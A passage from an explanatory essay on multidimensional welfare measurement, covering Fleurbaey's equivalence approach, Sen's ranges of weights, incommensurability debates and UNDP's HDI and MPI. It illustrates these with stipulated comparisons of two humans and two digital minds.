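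Tungodden and Vallentyne consider a privileged valuation, which would apply to everyone regardless of what their society accepts. It might express a moral ideal, such as human dignity, or it might be an average of people's actual valuations. They object that either choice needs a justification, and that neither allows the same change to be good for one person and bad for another. The average also requires comparing different people's wellbeing, which Tungodden and Vallentyne set out to avoid.

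An average would be especially unstable if some of the minds could copy themselves. Suppose two humans each give affiliation two thirds of the weight and two digital minds each give it one third, so the average is 50 per cent. If the digital minds made copies until there were 98 of them, the average would fall to 34 per cent, although none of the original four had changed the weight it gave affiliation.

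### Fleurbaey's fairness approach

A single standard overrides people's values, while measuring each person's satisfaction runs into Sen's worry about people who no longer want what they cannot get. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued that Rawls's index had to do one or the other. Fleurbaey's reply is that there is a third possibility, which he finds by examining three conditions on an index:

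- *Pareto Indifference*: someone is equally well off with any two bundles that she considers equally good.
- *Independence of Irrelevant Utilities*: a comparison of two people depends only on the utility each gets from their own bundle, and not on the utility they would get from others.
- *Ordinal Non-Comparability*: only the order in which people rank bundles matters, and not the numbers that represent it.

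Together these conditions mean that everyone who has anything is equally well off, whatever they have. The first two imply that two people with the same utility number are equally well off. The third lets an evaluator change the numbers as long as each person's ranking stays the same, so any two people can be given the same number.

Dropping Pareto Indifference leads to a single standard for everyone, and dropping Ordinal Non-Comparability leads to comparisons of satisfaction. Fleurbaey would drop Independence instead. He argues that people's rankings of their own bundles against a bundle neither has can be relevant. For example, if one person prefers an equal share of everything to what she has, and another prefers what he has to an equal share, there is a case for saying that she is worse off.

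The average of Ana's and Dex's shared levels is (A6.5, L7). Ana scores it at 20 and her own bundle at 17, so she would prefer the average. Dex scores it at 20.5 and its own bundle at 25, so it would prefer its own bundle. These preferences support ranking Dex above Ana without measuring how satisfied either is. The argument is less natural for functionings than for goods, because nobody can transfer friendships from Dex to Ana.

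### Reference bundles and what they cost

The *equivalence approach* turns this idea into an index. The evaluator chooses a reference bundle and asks each being what multiple of it would be exactly as good as its actual life. A being with a higher multiple counts as better off. The multiple depends on each being's own values, whereas the simple measure based on Gaertner and Xu's reference bundles depends only on the levels a being could reach.

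With (A1, L1) as the reference bundle, Ana scores the bundle at 3 and her life at 17, so her index is 17/3, or about 5.7. Dex also scores the bundle at 3 but its life at 25, so its index is 25/3, or about 8.3. With (A1, L6), Ana's index is 17/8, or about 2.1, and Dex's is 25/13, or about 1.9. Ana now ranks higher, even though Dex has more of both dimensions. Dex scores this learning-rich bundle at 13, while Ana scores it at 8, so Dex needs fewer multiples of it to match its life.

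The index therefore does not satisfy dominance in general. Fleurbaey proves that an index which respects everyone's preferences can satisfy dominance only on a "thin" set of bundles, where, of any two bundles, one has at least as much of everything as the other. The multiples of the reference bundle form such a set, so if Ana had (A2, L2) and Dex had (A3, L3), the index based on (A1, L1) would have to rank Dex higher.

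Economists have long criticised the choice of reference. According to Decancq and colleagues, a related money measure that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1974 lost popularity after critics argued that its reference values were arbitrary and that it could favour unequal distributions. Tungodden and Vallentyne add that a single reference bundle can be neutral for at most one group of matching preferences. Neutrality requires corresponding bundles to have the same index. For Ana and Dex, the reference bundle (A1, L1) meets this requirement, but (A1, L6) does not. If Dex valued a unit of learning as much as eight units of affiliation, a neutral reference bundle would need twice as much affiliation as learning.

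One response is to rank two beings only if every reference bundle would rank them the same way. This leads to the criterion that Decancq and Nys used in their survey of consumption and health. One person is better off than another if every bundle the first considers at least as good as their own life is one the second considers better than theirs. Dex fails this test against Ana because it scores (A2, L12) above its own life, 26 to 25, while Ana scores it below hers, 16 to 17. The criterion leaves them unranked. A single such bundle is enough to fail the test, which is why the criterion ranked far fewer pairs in the survey than dominance did.

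The equivalence approach can account for unshared dimensions if the evaluator fixes a reference level for each. Ana could say how much affiliation and learning, combined with full nourishment (N10), would be as good as her actual life. With a weight of one on nourishment, her life scores 25, so the answer is (N10, A5, L5) and her index is 5. A famine that reduced her nourishment from N8 to N1 would lower her index to about 2.7 but would not affect a comparison of the shared dimensions alone.

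Dex could answer the same question with control over its copies fixed at M10. Its life scores 31, so its index is 7 and it ranks above Ana. But M10 is a natural reference level only if it gives a digital mind all the control it could use. If the reference were M20, Dex's index would be about 3.7, and Ana would rank higher. The evaluator no longer needs Ana to have a view about copies or Dex to have a view about food, but still sets an exchange rate between the two by choosing which level of food to treat as equivalent to which level of control over copies.

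### Giving up continuity

The contradiction for the weaker forms of dominance depends on continuity, so an evaluator could keep those forms by allowing sudden changes in the ranking. Suppose affiliation has absolute priority, and each human's own weights for nourishment and learning count only when two bundles have the same affiliation. Ana could then be better off with (N8, A5, L4) and Ben with (N4, A5, L8). This ranking would never conflict with dominance that requires more of everything, because anyone with more of everything has more affiliation and so ranks higher.

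The slightly stronger form, which applies when one bundle has more of something and no less of anything else, would still lead to the same circle. It could compare Ana and Ben while both were at A5, and the circle would follow from their disagreement about nourishment and learning.

Tungodden and Vallentyne think absolute priority is implausible, because even the smallest gain in the favoured good would outweigh any loss of the others. In the example, people's own values would also matter only in exact ties.

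Most beings' preferences probably don't work like that. Suppose Ana would give up a little affiliation for a lot of learning, and would still do so if the amounts changed slightly. An index that follows her preferences must then be continuous in her case too. Giving up continuity therefore means overriding her values about almost every pair of lives she could lead.

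## Incomplete rankings from ranges of weights

Few people could say exactly how much weight nourishment should get relative to learning, but most would reject a weighting that ignored nourishment or counted nothing else. An evaluator can use these rough judgements to rule out the weightings that seem unreasonable. The evaluator then keeps only the rankings that hold under all the remaining weightings, called the *admissible weights*.

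### From partial comparability to the intersection approach

Sen first developed this method for comparing people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) pointed out that economists had concentrated on two extremes, with Alfred Marshall assuming that different people's welfare is fully comparable and Lionel Robbins that it isn't comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements fall in between. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We can accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't compare each Roman's welfare exactly with everyone else's.

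The calculation needs an exchange rate between people's units of welfare. Suppose Nero gained 10 of his units from the fire, and the other Romans together lost 1,000 of theirs. If one of Nero's units could be worth anywhere from 0.05 to 20 of theirs, his gain was worth between 0.5 and 200 of their units. The fire did more harm than good at every rate in that range. The answer would be undetermined only if one of his units could be worth 100 or more of theirs.

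Sen called this *partial comparability*. If the range contains a single rate, an evaluator can compare the total gains and losses from any change. If it contains every positive rate, the evaluator can judge only the changes that the Pareto principle already covers, in which no one's gain must be weighed against another's loss.

In his 1985 lectures, Sen applied the same idea to functionings. He thought it overambitious to look for an exact set of weights, and suggested confining each weight to a range, which could be wide. Narrowing the ranges ranks more pairs. Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, quote an example that Sen gave in 1992. One bundle has one unit of x and two of y, and the other has two of x and one of y. Dominance cannot rank them, because the first has more y and the second has more x. But if a unit of x counts as a half, a third, a quarter or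 a fifth of a unit of y, the first bundle is better under all four weightings. It scores 2.5 against 2 if x counts for a half, and 2.2 against 1.4 if x counts for a fifth.

The *intersection approach* extends this from weights to criteria of any kind. It ranks one option above another only if every criterion does. The criteria may belong to different people. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery, although Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger place in the society that followed. They could agree that a society without slavery was better than one with it, without agreeing on which society was best.

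Cato (2020), in *Extending the Intersection Approach*, objects that the intersection approach leaves too many pairs unranked. One of his alternatives, the union approach, counts an option as at least as good as another if at least one criterion does, so disagreements become ties. Cato shows that this can produce odd results. Suppose one criterion ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, and another ranks them y, z, x. The criteria disagree about how x compares with y and z, so x ties with both, even though y ranks above z on both criteria.

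Some philosophers who don't insist on transitivity would still reject that pattern. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, as long as they are Suzumura consistent. Like Tungodden and Vallentyne's Consistency, this condition rules out circles of comparisons that include a "better", such as the one from y to z to x and back to y.

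### Checking only the extreme weightings

Let *n*, *a*, *l* and *m* be the weights on nourishment, affiliation, learning and control over copies. None of them is negative, and they add up to one. One bundle ranks above another if its weighted sum is higher under every admissible weighting.

A range contains infinitely many weightings, but an evaluator who uses weighted sums needs to check only a few. If the limits are simple ones, such as "*n* is at most 0.2", the admissible weightings form a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Every weighting in the shape is an average of the corners, though some corners may count more than others. One bundle's lead over another is its score minus the other's. Because each score is a sum of levels multiplied by weights, the lead at any weighting in the shape is the same average of the leads at the corners. If the lead is positive at every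 corner, it is therefore positive at every admissible weighting. If it is zero or negative at any corner, the first bundle can't be ranked above the second, because that corner is itself an admissible weighting.

If the weights have no further limits, each corner of the allowed range puts all the weight on one dimension, so one capability set ranks above another only if it scores higher on every dimension. A single allowed weighting, by contrast, ranks every pair that doesn't tie.

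### Results for the four minds

If missing functionings score zero, Ana has (N8, A6, L5, M0), Ben has (N5, A4, L5, M0), Dex has (N0, A7, L9, M6) and Eli has (N0, A3, L4, M2). The results below follow from these stipulated numbers.

Ana's lead over Eli is 8*n* + 3*a* + *l* − 2*m*, and Ben's is 5*n* + *a* + *l* − 2*m*. For any given *m*, both leads are smallest when all the remaining weight goes to learning, so that *l* is 1 − *m*. Each lead is then 1 − 3*m*, which is positive whenever *m* is below one third. So although dominance could not rank either Ana or Ben against Eli, both rank above him if control over copies gets less than a third of the weight, however the evaluator divides the rest.

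Comparing Dex with Ana requires narrower limits. Dex's lead is *a* + 4*l* + 6*m* − 8*n*. Suppose *n* is at most 0.2 and each of the other weights is at least 0.15. The lead is smallest when nourishment has its maximum weight of 0.2 and affiliation, where Dex is only one level ahead, has as much of the rest as possible. Then *a* is 0.5, *l* and *m* are each 0.15, and the lead is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.6 = 0.4. Dex therefore ranks above Ana under every weighting within these limits.

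Someone who thinks food matters more may not accept a limit of 0.2. Suppose instead that each of the four weights can range from 0.1 to 0.3. At each corner of this range, one weight is 0.1 and the other three are 0.3.

| Dimension with weight 0.1 | Ana | Ben | Dex | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: nourishment | 4.1 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| A: affiliation | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| L: learning | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
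| M: control over stored state and copies | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Ana and Dex both rank above Ben, and Ben ranks above Eli. Ana and Dex are the only unranked pair, because Ana scores higher when M has the low weight and Dex scores higher otherwise. Someone who wants to help the worst off of the four doesn't need to rank Ana against Dex, since Eli has the lowest score in every row.

The ranking can also become complete while the weights are still inexact. If *n* is at most 0.2, every other weight is at least 0.15, and *m* is at most 0.3, the order is Dex, Ana, Ben, Eli under every admissible weighting. According to Bellanca and Biggeri, Sen showed that the ranking is usually complete well before the evaluator has reduced the weights to a single set.

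With ranges of weights, we still have to decide how to score missing functionings. If these score 10 instead of zero, Ben has (N5, A4, L5, M10) and Eli has (N10, A3, L4, M2). When M has a weight of 0.1 and the others have 0.3, Eli scores 5.3 and Ben 5.2. Ben is ahead at the other three corners, so the two become unranked and Eli is no longer clearly the worst off.

### What could justify a range between unlike minds

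For humans, surveys can provide some evidence. Sen cites a study of poverty in Britain by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, who used long questionnaires and found considerable agreement about which goods people need. A similar survey could ask people how they would trade food against schooling. But no human or digital mind in the example could draw on experience to compare nourishment with control over copies.

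An evaluator could start from the trade-offs that each kind of mind can make. Suppose humans and digital minds agree that affiliation and learning count equally. Humans also count a unit of nourishment as worth one of learning, and digital minds say the same about control over copies. If a unit of learning were worth exactly as much in both kinds of life, all four weights would be equal. If it might be worth up to *k* times as much in one kind of life as in the other, the evaluator could give N, A and L a weight of 1 and let M's weight run from 1/*k* to *k*. (These weights don't add up to one, but dividing them all by their total would not change any ranking.)

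Ana then scores 19, Ben 14, Dex 16 + 6*m* and Eli 7 + 2*m*. As *k* grows, the rankings disappear one at a time. Dex ranks above Ana only while *k* is below 2. Ben ranks above Eli until *k* reaches 3.5, and Ana ranks above Eli until it reaches 6. If *k* is 3, for example, Ana and Dex can't be ranked against each other, but Eli is still last. The calculation applies the uncertainty only to M, and applying it to affiliation and learning as well would make the comparisons harder.

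The size of *k* may depend on how different the minds are. Suppose two brains work in exactly the same way. If we can compare one being's experiences with each other, we can compare experiences across the two brains by matching each state of one with the same state of the other. Then suppose some of the neurons that make pain unpleasant are less sensitive in the second brain. The same injury should be no worse for the second being, and may be slightly less bad. By comparing the second being's pain with slightly milder pains in the first brain, we might conclude that it is between 0 and 0.01 units less unpleasant than the first being's pain, even if there is no fact about where in that range the difference falls.

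A long series of small changes could connect much less similar brains, but the uncertainty can add up. If one change adds between 1 and 4 units of unpleasantness and another removes between 1 and 3, the combined effect could be anything from a reduction of 2 to an increase of 3. After another such pair, the range would run from a reduction of 4 to an increase of 6. On this view, comparisons are fairly precise between similar minds and become vaguer as the minds differ more, until the range is too wide to be useful.

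One objection is that adding up the ranges can exaggerate the uncertainty. If a change adds between 1 and 3 units and the next change reverses it, the total effect is zero, but adding the ranges gives −2 to 2. Several chains of changes may also connect the same two minds. If one chain puts the difference between −4 and 6 and another puts it between −2 and 9, the difference must lie between −2 and 6. A long chain therefore doesn't prove that two minds are hard to compare.

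A range of weights can be too wide to help with any decision, even if comparisons only ever become less precise and never impossible. Suppose a nematode's welfare in a given second could be anything from 10<sup>−17</sup> of a human's to the same as a human's. The total for a thousand nematodes would then be anywhere from almost nothing to a thousand times the human's, so an evaluator could state the range and still not know whether to help the nematodes or the human.

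The argument also relies on a way of measuring how similar two minds are. A program that copied Ana's brain exactly would be very similar to her if only the way a mind functions matters, but it might be less similar to her than a crab is if biological material matters. Dex is not a copy of Ana's brain, and nobody has described a chain of minds connecting it to her.

Even with such a chain, comparing how unpleasant pains are would not show how much weight to give each functioning. The minds in the middle of the chain might be more helpful. One that had both a body to feed and copies to control could say how it would trade off feeding its body against controlling its copies. Its answer would be evidence about Ana and Dex only if having both didn't change how much it valued each.

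### Incompleteness that inquiry could remove

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes two reasons why a pair may be unranked. *Tentative* incompleteness exists because someone lacks information or hasn't finished thinking, and more inquiry could remove it. *Assertive* incompleteness remains after the reasoning has gone as far as it can.

Sen illustrates assertive incompleteness with a man called Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf might reflect fully and still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. But he could be certain that losing Nineveh would be better than losing all of Syria, so leaving one pair unranked need not be a sign of lazy thinking.

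Two options are unranked only when good reasons fail to put either one ahead. Lacking a common unit of measurement does not by itself prevent us from ranking lives and monuments. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although nobody measures the two in the same unit.

Some of the incompleteness in ranking Ana and Dex is probably tentative. Researchers might discover that digital minds with little control over their copies also lose their friends and forget what they learn. An evaluator would then have reason to raise the lower limit on M's weight, and at a high enough limit Dex would rank above Ana. But people who agreed on every such fact could still disagree about how much a well-fed life is worth compared with a secure digital one. If none of them had made a mistake, the remaining incompleteness would be assertive.

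### Vagueness

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for pairs like Ana and Dex. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not the other. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, describe this test as important for later research.

Suppose each weight can again be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and Ana's nourishment improves from 8 to 8.1. This makes her better off under every weighting, but raises her score by at most 0.03. Dex is still ahead at three corners and Ana at one, so the pair remains unranked. As with bundles unranked by dominance, this shows that the two aren't tied. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*, and it doesn't explain what relation does hold between Ana and Dex.

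According to the philosopher John Broome, the relation is vague. In *Value Incommensurability* he compares a reddish orange with colours that run from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and bluish purple definitely isn't. For some colours in between, "redder than this orange" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Broome assumes that a vague term has several acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them.

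The intersection approach has the same structure if we treat each admissible weighting as a sharpening of "better off". "Ana is better off than Eli" is then definitely true, and "Ana is better off than Dex" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But every weighting ranks all pairs, so it is definitely true that one of Ana and Dex is at least as well off as the other, even if it is indeterminate which. On Sen's account of Ashraf, by contrast, "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" are both false. Broome calls a case *hard* incommensurateness when it is definite that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, and he argues that betterness has no such cases.

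One of his arguments uses what he calls the *collapsing principle*. Suppose Dex is definitely not better off than Ana, but it isn't definite that Ana is not better off than Dex. Ana then seems to have the stronger claim to being better off, and the principle implies that she definitely is. If the principle is true, it rules out hard incommensurateness.

*Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, by the philosopher Luke Elson, gives a counterexample. Elson prefers holidays in large countries, but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better. That can be true only if France is definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies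 that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Elson concludes that the principle is either false or, if there are no borderline cases, empty.

Broome accepts the counterexample but considers it contrived, and still treats the principle as some evidence for his view. Elson also defends the vagueness view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, but without using the principle.

Broome's other general argument is that incommensurateness comes in degrees. In the example, if Dex's learning falls to 8, it leads Ana at only two of the four corners and ties with her at a third. At 9 it leads at three corners, and above 10 it leads at all four. It seems natural to say that Dex comes closer to being better off than Ana as its learning improves. Vagueness explains this easily, because more sharpenings put Dex ahead as its learning rises. It would be harder to say what was increasing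 if, throughout a zone, it were simply false that either was better off.

Broome also argues from choice in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, contending that vagueness gives the best account of a classic problem about what people ought to do when their options are incommensurate. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, combines vagueness with other explanations in a formal model where some comparisons are vague and some options are incommensurable in other ways. For Ana and Dex, this would allow the limits on M's weight to be vague while the disagreement between weightings well inside those limits was final.

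### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if one is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the other. She calls this fourth relation *parity*.

Chang's best-known argument starts with Mozart and a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly the more creative artist, so the two are comparable. She then considers a series of slightly better sculptors, ending with Michelangelo. She claims that a small improvement in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. But the small-improvement argument suggests that they aren't equally good, and neither seems better, so the remaining possibility is that they are on a par.

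One could build a similar series from Eli to Dex by raising Eli's affiliation, learning and control over copies a little at a time. Ana and Eli are comparable, since Ana ranks above Eli. If Chang's claim is right, Ana and Dex are comparable too. Neither ranks above the other and they aren't equal, so they would be on a par.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about small steps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Someone who thinks "comparable" is vague in the same way can accept that no single step in the series seems to matter and still deny that Ana and Dex are comparable.

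The list of ranked pairs can't be used to decide which of these accounts is right, because all of them are compatible with Ana and Dex both ranking above Ben, and Ben above Eli. The accounts differ on whether it is a mistake to say that Dex is better off than Ana, and perhaps on how one should choose between them.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every available alternative, and *maximal* if no available alternative is better. Sen took the distinction from the mathematical work published under the name Bourbaki. An optimal option is always maximal, but when two options are unranked against each other and both are better than everything else, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

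Sen argues that a rational choice need only be maximal, meaning that no alternative is ranked above it. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. Sen supposes that the donkey can't work out which haystack is better, since if it considered them equally good, as on the usual reading, it would have no reason to hesitate. Either haystack is better than starving, and neither is ranked above the other. Both are therefore maximal, and the donkey should eat from one of them rather than hold out for an optimal choice.

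Bellanca and Biggeri think this makes incompleteness look too harmless. In another version of the story, an exhausted donkey reaches a crossroads with oats in one direction and water in the other. It needs both but can reach only one, so it will die whichever way it goes. They also describe a mother who can afford music lessons for only one of her equally gifted twins. Tossing a coin would be a maximal choice, but it seems unjust and senseless to her because she wants a reason she can live with. Others might think a coin toss is the fairest way to decide, since neither child has a better claim. Still, the example shows that someone who has found the maximal options may also care how they choose among them.

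Suppose a fund has one unit of resources to give to Ana, Dex or Eli, and gives priority to whoever is worst off. If each weight lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the fund should give the unit to Eli, who ranks below both others. It doesn't have to know whether Ana or Dex is better off.

If the fund allows weights from 0 to 0.5, it no longer gets that answer. Eli leads Ana by 3 to 2.5 when learning and control over copies each get half the weight, but Ana leads by 7 to 1.5 when nourishment and affiliation each get half, so the fund can't rank the two. Dex still ranks above Eli, so giving the unit to Dex is worse than giving it to Eli. The fund may give it to either Ana or Eli, but not to Dex.

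### A series of permissible choices

Choosing a maximal option each time can still lead to a bad result. Gray's lecture slides on rational choice, *Optimization and Maximization*, compare saving a life with winning a smaller or a larger sum of money. Someone may judge that saving the life is unranked against both sums. If only two options are available at a time, this person could give up the larger sum for the chance to save the life, and then give up that chance for the smaller sum. Each exchange is permissible because it is between unranked options, but the person ends up with less money and hasn't saved anyone.

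The same thing could happen to the fund. Suppose it has set aside the unit for Ana, and each time it moves a grant, a tenth of a unit is used up. The fund moves the grant to Eli, who would now receive 0.9. This is permissible because Ana and Eli are unranked. Later, the fund moves the grant back to Ana, which is permissible for the same reason. Ana now receives 0.8 instead of 1, and nobody else has gained anything. This is worse than leaving the grant alone under every admissible weighting.

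One reply is that the fund should have compared whole plans. Moving the grant to Eli and back is worse than doing nothing, so the plan was never maximal. This reply works only if the fund knows in advance that it will have a chance to move the grant back.

The fund could also refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After moving the grant to Eli, it could not give Ana 0.8, because it had turned down the chance to give her 1. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that incommensurability leaves room for such criteria, including how well an option fits with one's previous choices. But a new manager who didn't know the grant's history would see only a choice between 0.9 for Eli and 0.8 for Ana, and it is hard to explain why an option that no longer exists should make one of these impermissible.

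A third solution is to choose one admissible weighting at the start and use it for every decision. Under a single weighting, either Ana or Eli counts as worse off, or they tie. The fund would never pay to move the grant away from whoever was worse off, and if they tied, it would have no reason to pay for a move. The fund would avoid the loss without having to claim that its weighting is the only reasonable one. However, in the example, its choice of weighting would still decide whether Ana or Eli received the help.

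## Deliberately chosen weights and a single index

Many organisations choose one set of weights and publish a single score, even though other weights would also be reasonable. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries this way since 1990 with its Human Development Index (HDI). Since 2010 it has also published the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which counts the deprivations of individual households.

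### The Human Development Index

UNDP first puts each of the HDI's three dimensions, health, education and income, on a scale from 0 to 1:

dimension index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the limits are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 and $75,000 for income per head. Education is the average of two indices, one for the years of schooling children can expect (0 to 18) and one for the years adults have had (0 to 15). UNDP uses the logarithm of income because it assumes an extra dollar adds less to people's capabilities as they get richer.

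Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three indices. It is now their geometric mean:

old HDI = (health + education + income) / 3

new HDI = (health × education × income)<sup>1/3</sup>

In 2023, for example, life expectancy in Benin was 60.8 years, which gives a health index of 40.8/65, or 0.628. Its education index was 0.396 and its income index 0.550, so its HDI was 0.515. The old formula would have given 0.525.

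UNDP made the change because the old formula let a country make up for any shortfall in one dimension with a high enough score in another. Suppose one country scores 0.7 on all three dimensions, and a second scores 0.9 on two and 0.3 on the third. The arithmetic mean is 0.7 for both. The geometric mean is still 0.7 for the first country, but only 0.62 for the second.

### The price of a year of life

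An index that combines health and income implies a rate at which gains in one offset losses in the other. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out how much extra income would keep a country's HDI unchanged if its life expectancy fell by a year.

The rate follows from the formula. Let *Y* be income per head, *m* the minimum income on the scale, and *T* life expectancy. The new HDI multiplies the three indices, so only proportional changes matter. One more year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1/(*T* − 20). A small gain of *d* dollars raises the income index by a fraction of about *d*/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/*m*)). The two are equal when *d* is

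*Y* × ln(*Y*/*m*) / (*T* − 20)

For Benin, with the current limits, this comes to about $340 a year per head, or 9 per cent of its income.

Ravallion's results for the 2010 index were much more extreme. It valued a year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although income per head differed only by a factor of 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year would have increased its HDI. Zimbabwe's value was so low because its income was barely above the minimum, which made ln(*Y*/*m*) almost zero. Zimbabwe was an unusual case, but the next lowest value, for Liberia, was only $5.51. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found the opposite problem with education, which the index valued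 at many times the economic return to extra schooling.

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended it in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (Rodríguez, 2010). He argued that critics should ask whether the new method makes sense, rather than which countries it makes look worse. According to *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010), he also objected to putting a price on longevity at all. Ravallion answered that a trade-off is the ratio of two weights, so anyone who chooses the weights also chooses the trade-offs.

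Fleurbaey (2018) gave a better defence in *On Human Development Indicators*, replying to the economist Sudhir Anand. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) compared how much each dimension adds to the old and new indices, and preferred the old one because it values a year of life equally for rich and poor. Fleurbaey replied that anyone given an extra year would rather spend it with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so an index of how well people are doing should count the Italian year as the larger gain. It doesn't follow that saving lives in Italy is more important, because people in Zimbabwe are worse off and may have a stronger claim to help. Fleurbaey treats that as a separate judgement, and he criticises UNDP for publishing countries' scores without making it. His argument explains why the value of a year should rise with income, but it doesn't justify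 a value of 51 cents.

Ravallion wanted to replace the formula with one by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* reports that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. Critics can object to the trade-offs and the rankings because they already have opinions about roughly what a year of life is worth and how countries compare. An evaluator comparing Ana and Dex has no such opinions to test a formula against.

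### Zeros in a geometric mean

If missing functionings score zero, the geometric mean is zero for all four minds in the example, because each lacks either nourishment or control over copies. Their scores would stay at zero even if Ana starved or Dex made twice as many friends.

Fleurbaey says this formula makes sense only if a zero marks a situation so catastrophic that success in other areas no longer matters, as when someone has too little to eat to stay alive. He doesn't think a lack of formal schooling is that serious, since people who cannot read may still have rich lives. He therefore suggests adding a constant to everyone's years of schooling to represent what they learn at home. By his test, Dex should not score zero for nourishment, because Dex loses nothing else by not eating.

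UNDP also adds one year to everybody's total when it measures inequality in schooling, because it uses a geometric mean, which doesn't allow zeros. An evaluator could similarly count each missing functioning as 1. The geometric mean is then 3.9 for Ana and 4.4 for Dex. But if missing nourishment counts as 0.5 and missing control as 1, Dex's score falls to 3.7 and Ana is ahead. With an arithmetic mean and equal weights, the same change would lower Dex's score by only an eighth of a point.

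### Counting deprivations

The MPI uses a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed. The method records only whether a household falls below a minimum on each indicator. UNDP's *2025 gMPI Technical Note 1* (2025) lists ten indicators, grouped into the same three dimensions as the HDI, and each dimension carries a third of the weight.

| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
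|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | A member under 70 is undernourished | 1/6 |
| | Child mortality | A child has died in the last five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | No member old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| | School attendance | A child of school age is not attending | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
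| | Sanitation | It has no adequate toilet of its own | 1/18 |
| | Drinking water | Safe water is absent or 30 minutes' walk away, there and back | 1/18 |
| | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| | Housing | The floor, walls or roof are of poor materials | 1/18 |
| | Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one item such as a radio or bicycle | 1/18 |

A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations. Everyone in the household counts as poor if the score is at least one third. A household with an undernourished child, no electricity, a wood fire and a shared toilet scores 1/6 + 3/18, which is exactly one third. If it got its own adequate toilet, its score would fall to 5/18 and it would no longer count as poor. A country's MPI is the share of its people who are poor, multiplied by the average score of the poor.

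UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people are poor, 18.9 per cent of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is 51.4 per cent. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the total has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update, the first increase since the index began.

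*Normative Choices in Measurement Design* calls the HDI's weights "precision weights" because they have to give the right value to every change in a dimension, from any starting level. The weights in a counting method such as the MPI only have to reflect how serious one deprivation is compared with another.

This example applies the method to the four minds, counting any level below 5 as a deprivation and weighting the dimensions equally. Ben is then deprived in affiliation, and Eli is deprived in affiliation, learning and control over its copies. Their scores also depend on how an evaluator treats missing functionings.

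| A missing functioning counts as | Ana | Ben | Dex | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deprivation | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| No deprivation | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Nothing, and the other three share its weight | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

With a cut-off of one third, Eli is poor in every row, Ben is poor in the first and third, and Ana and Dex are never poor. The third row resembles how the MPI shares a missing indicator's weight among the others in the same dimension when a country's survey lacks that indicator. Someone has to choose a minimum for nourishment and for control over copies, but doesn't have to decide how much of one is worth a unit of the other. Equal weights still imply that falling below one minimum is as bad as falling below the other. The method also can't determine whether Ana or Dex is better off.

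### Do the rankings survive other weights?

In *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2022) tested the MPI with three other weightings, each giving half the weight to one dimension and a quarter to each of the others. Under the usual weights, one country was significantly poorer than the other in 5,072 of the 5,356 possible pairs of 104 countries. Nearly 90 per cent of those rankings held under all three alternatives. The share was 96 per cent among Arab states and 76 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific, though each region has fewer than fifteen countries.

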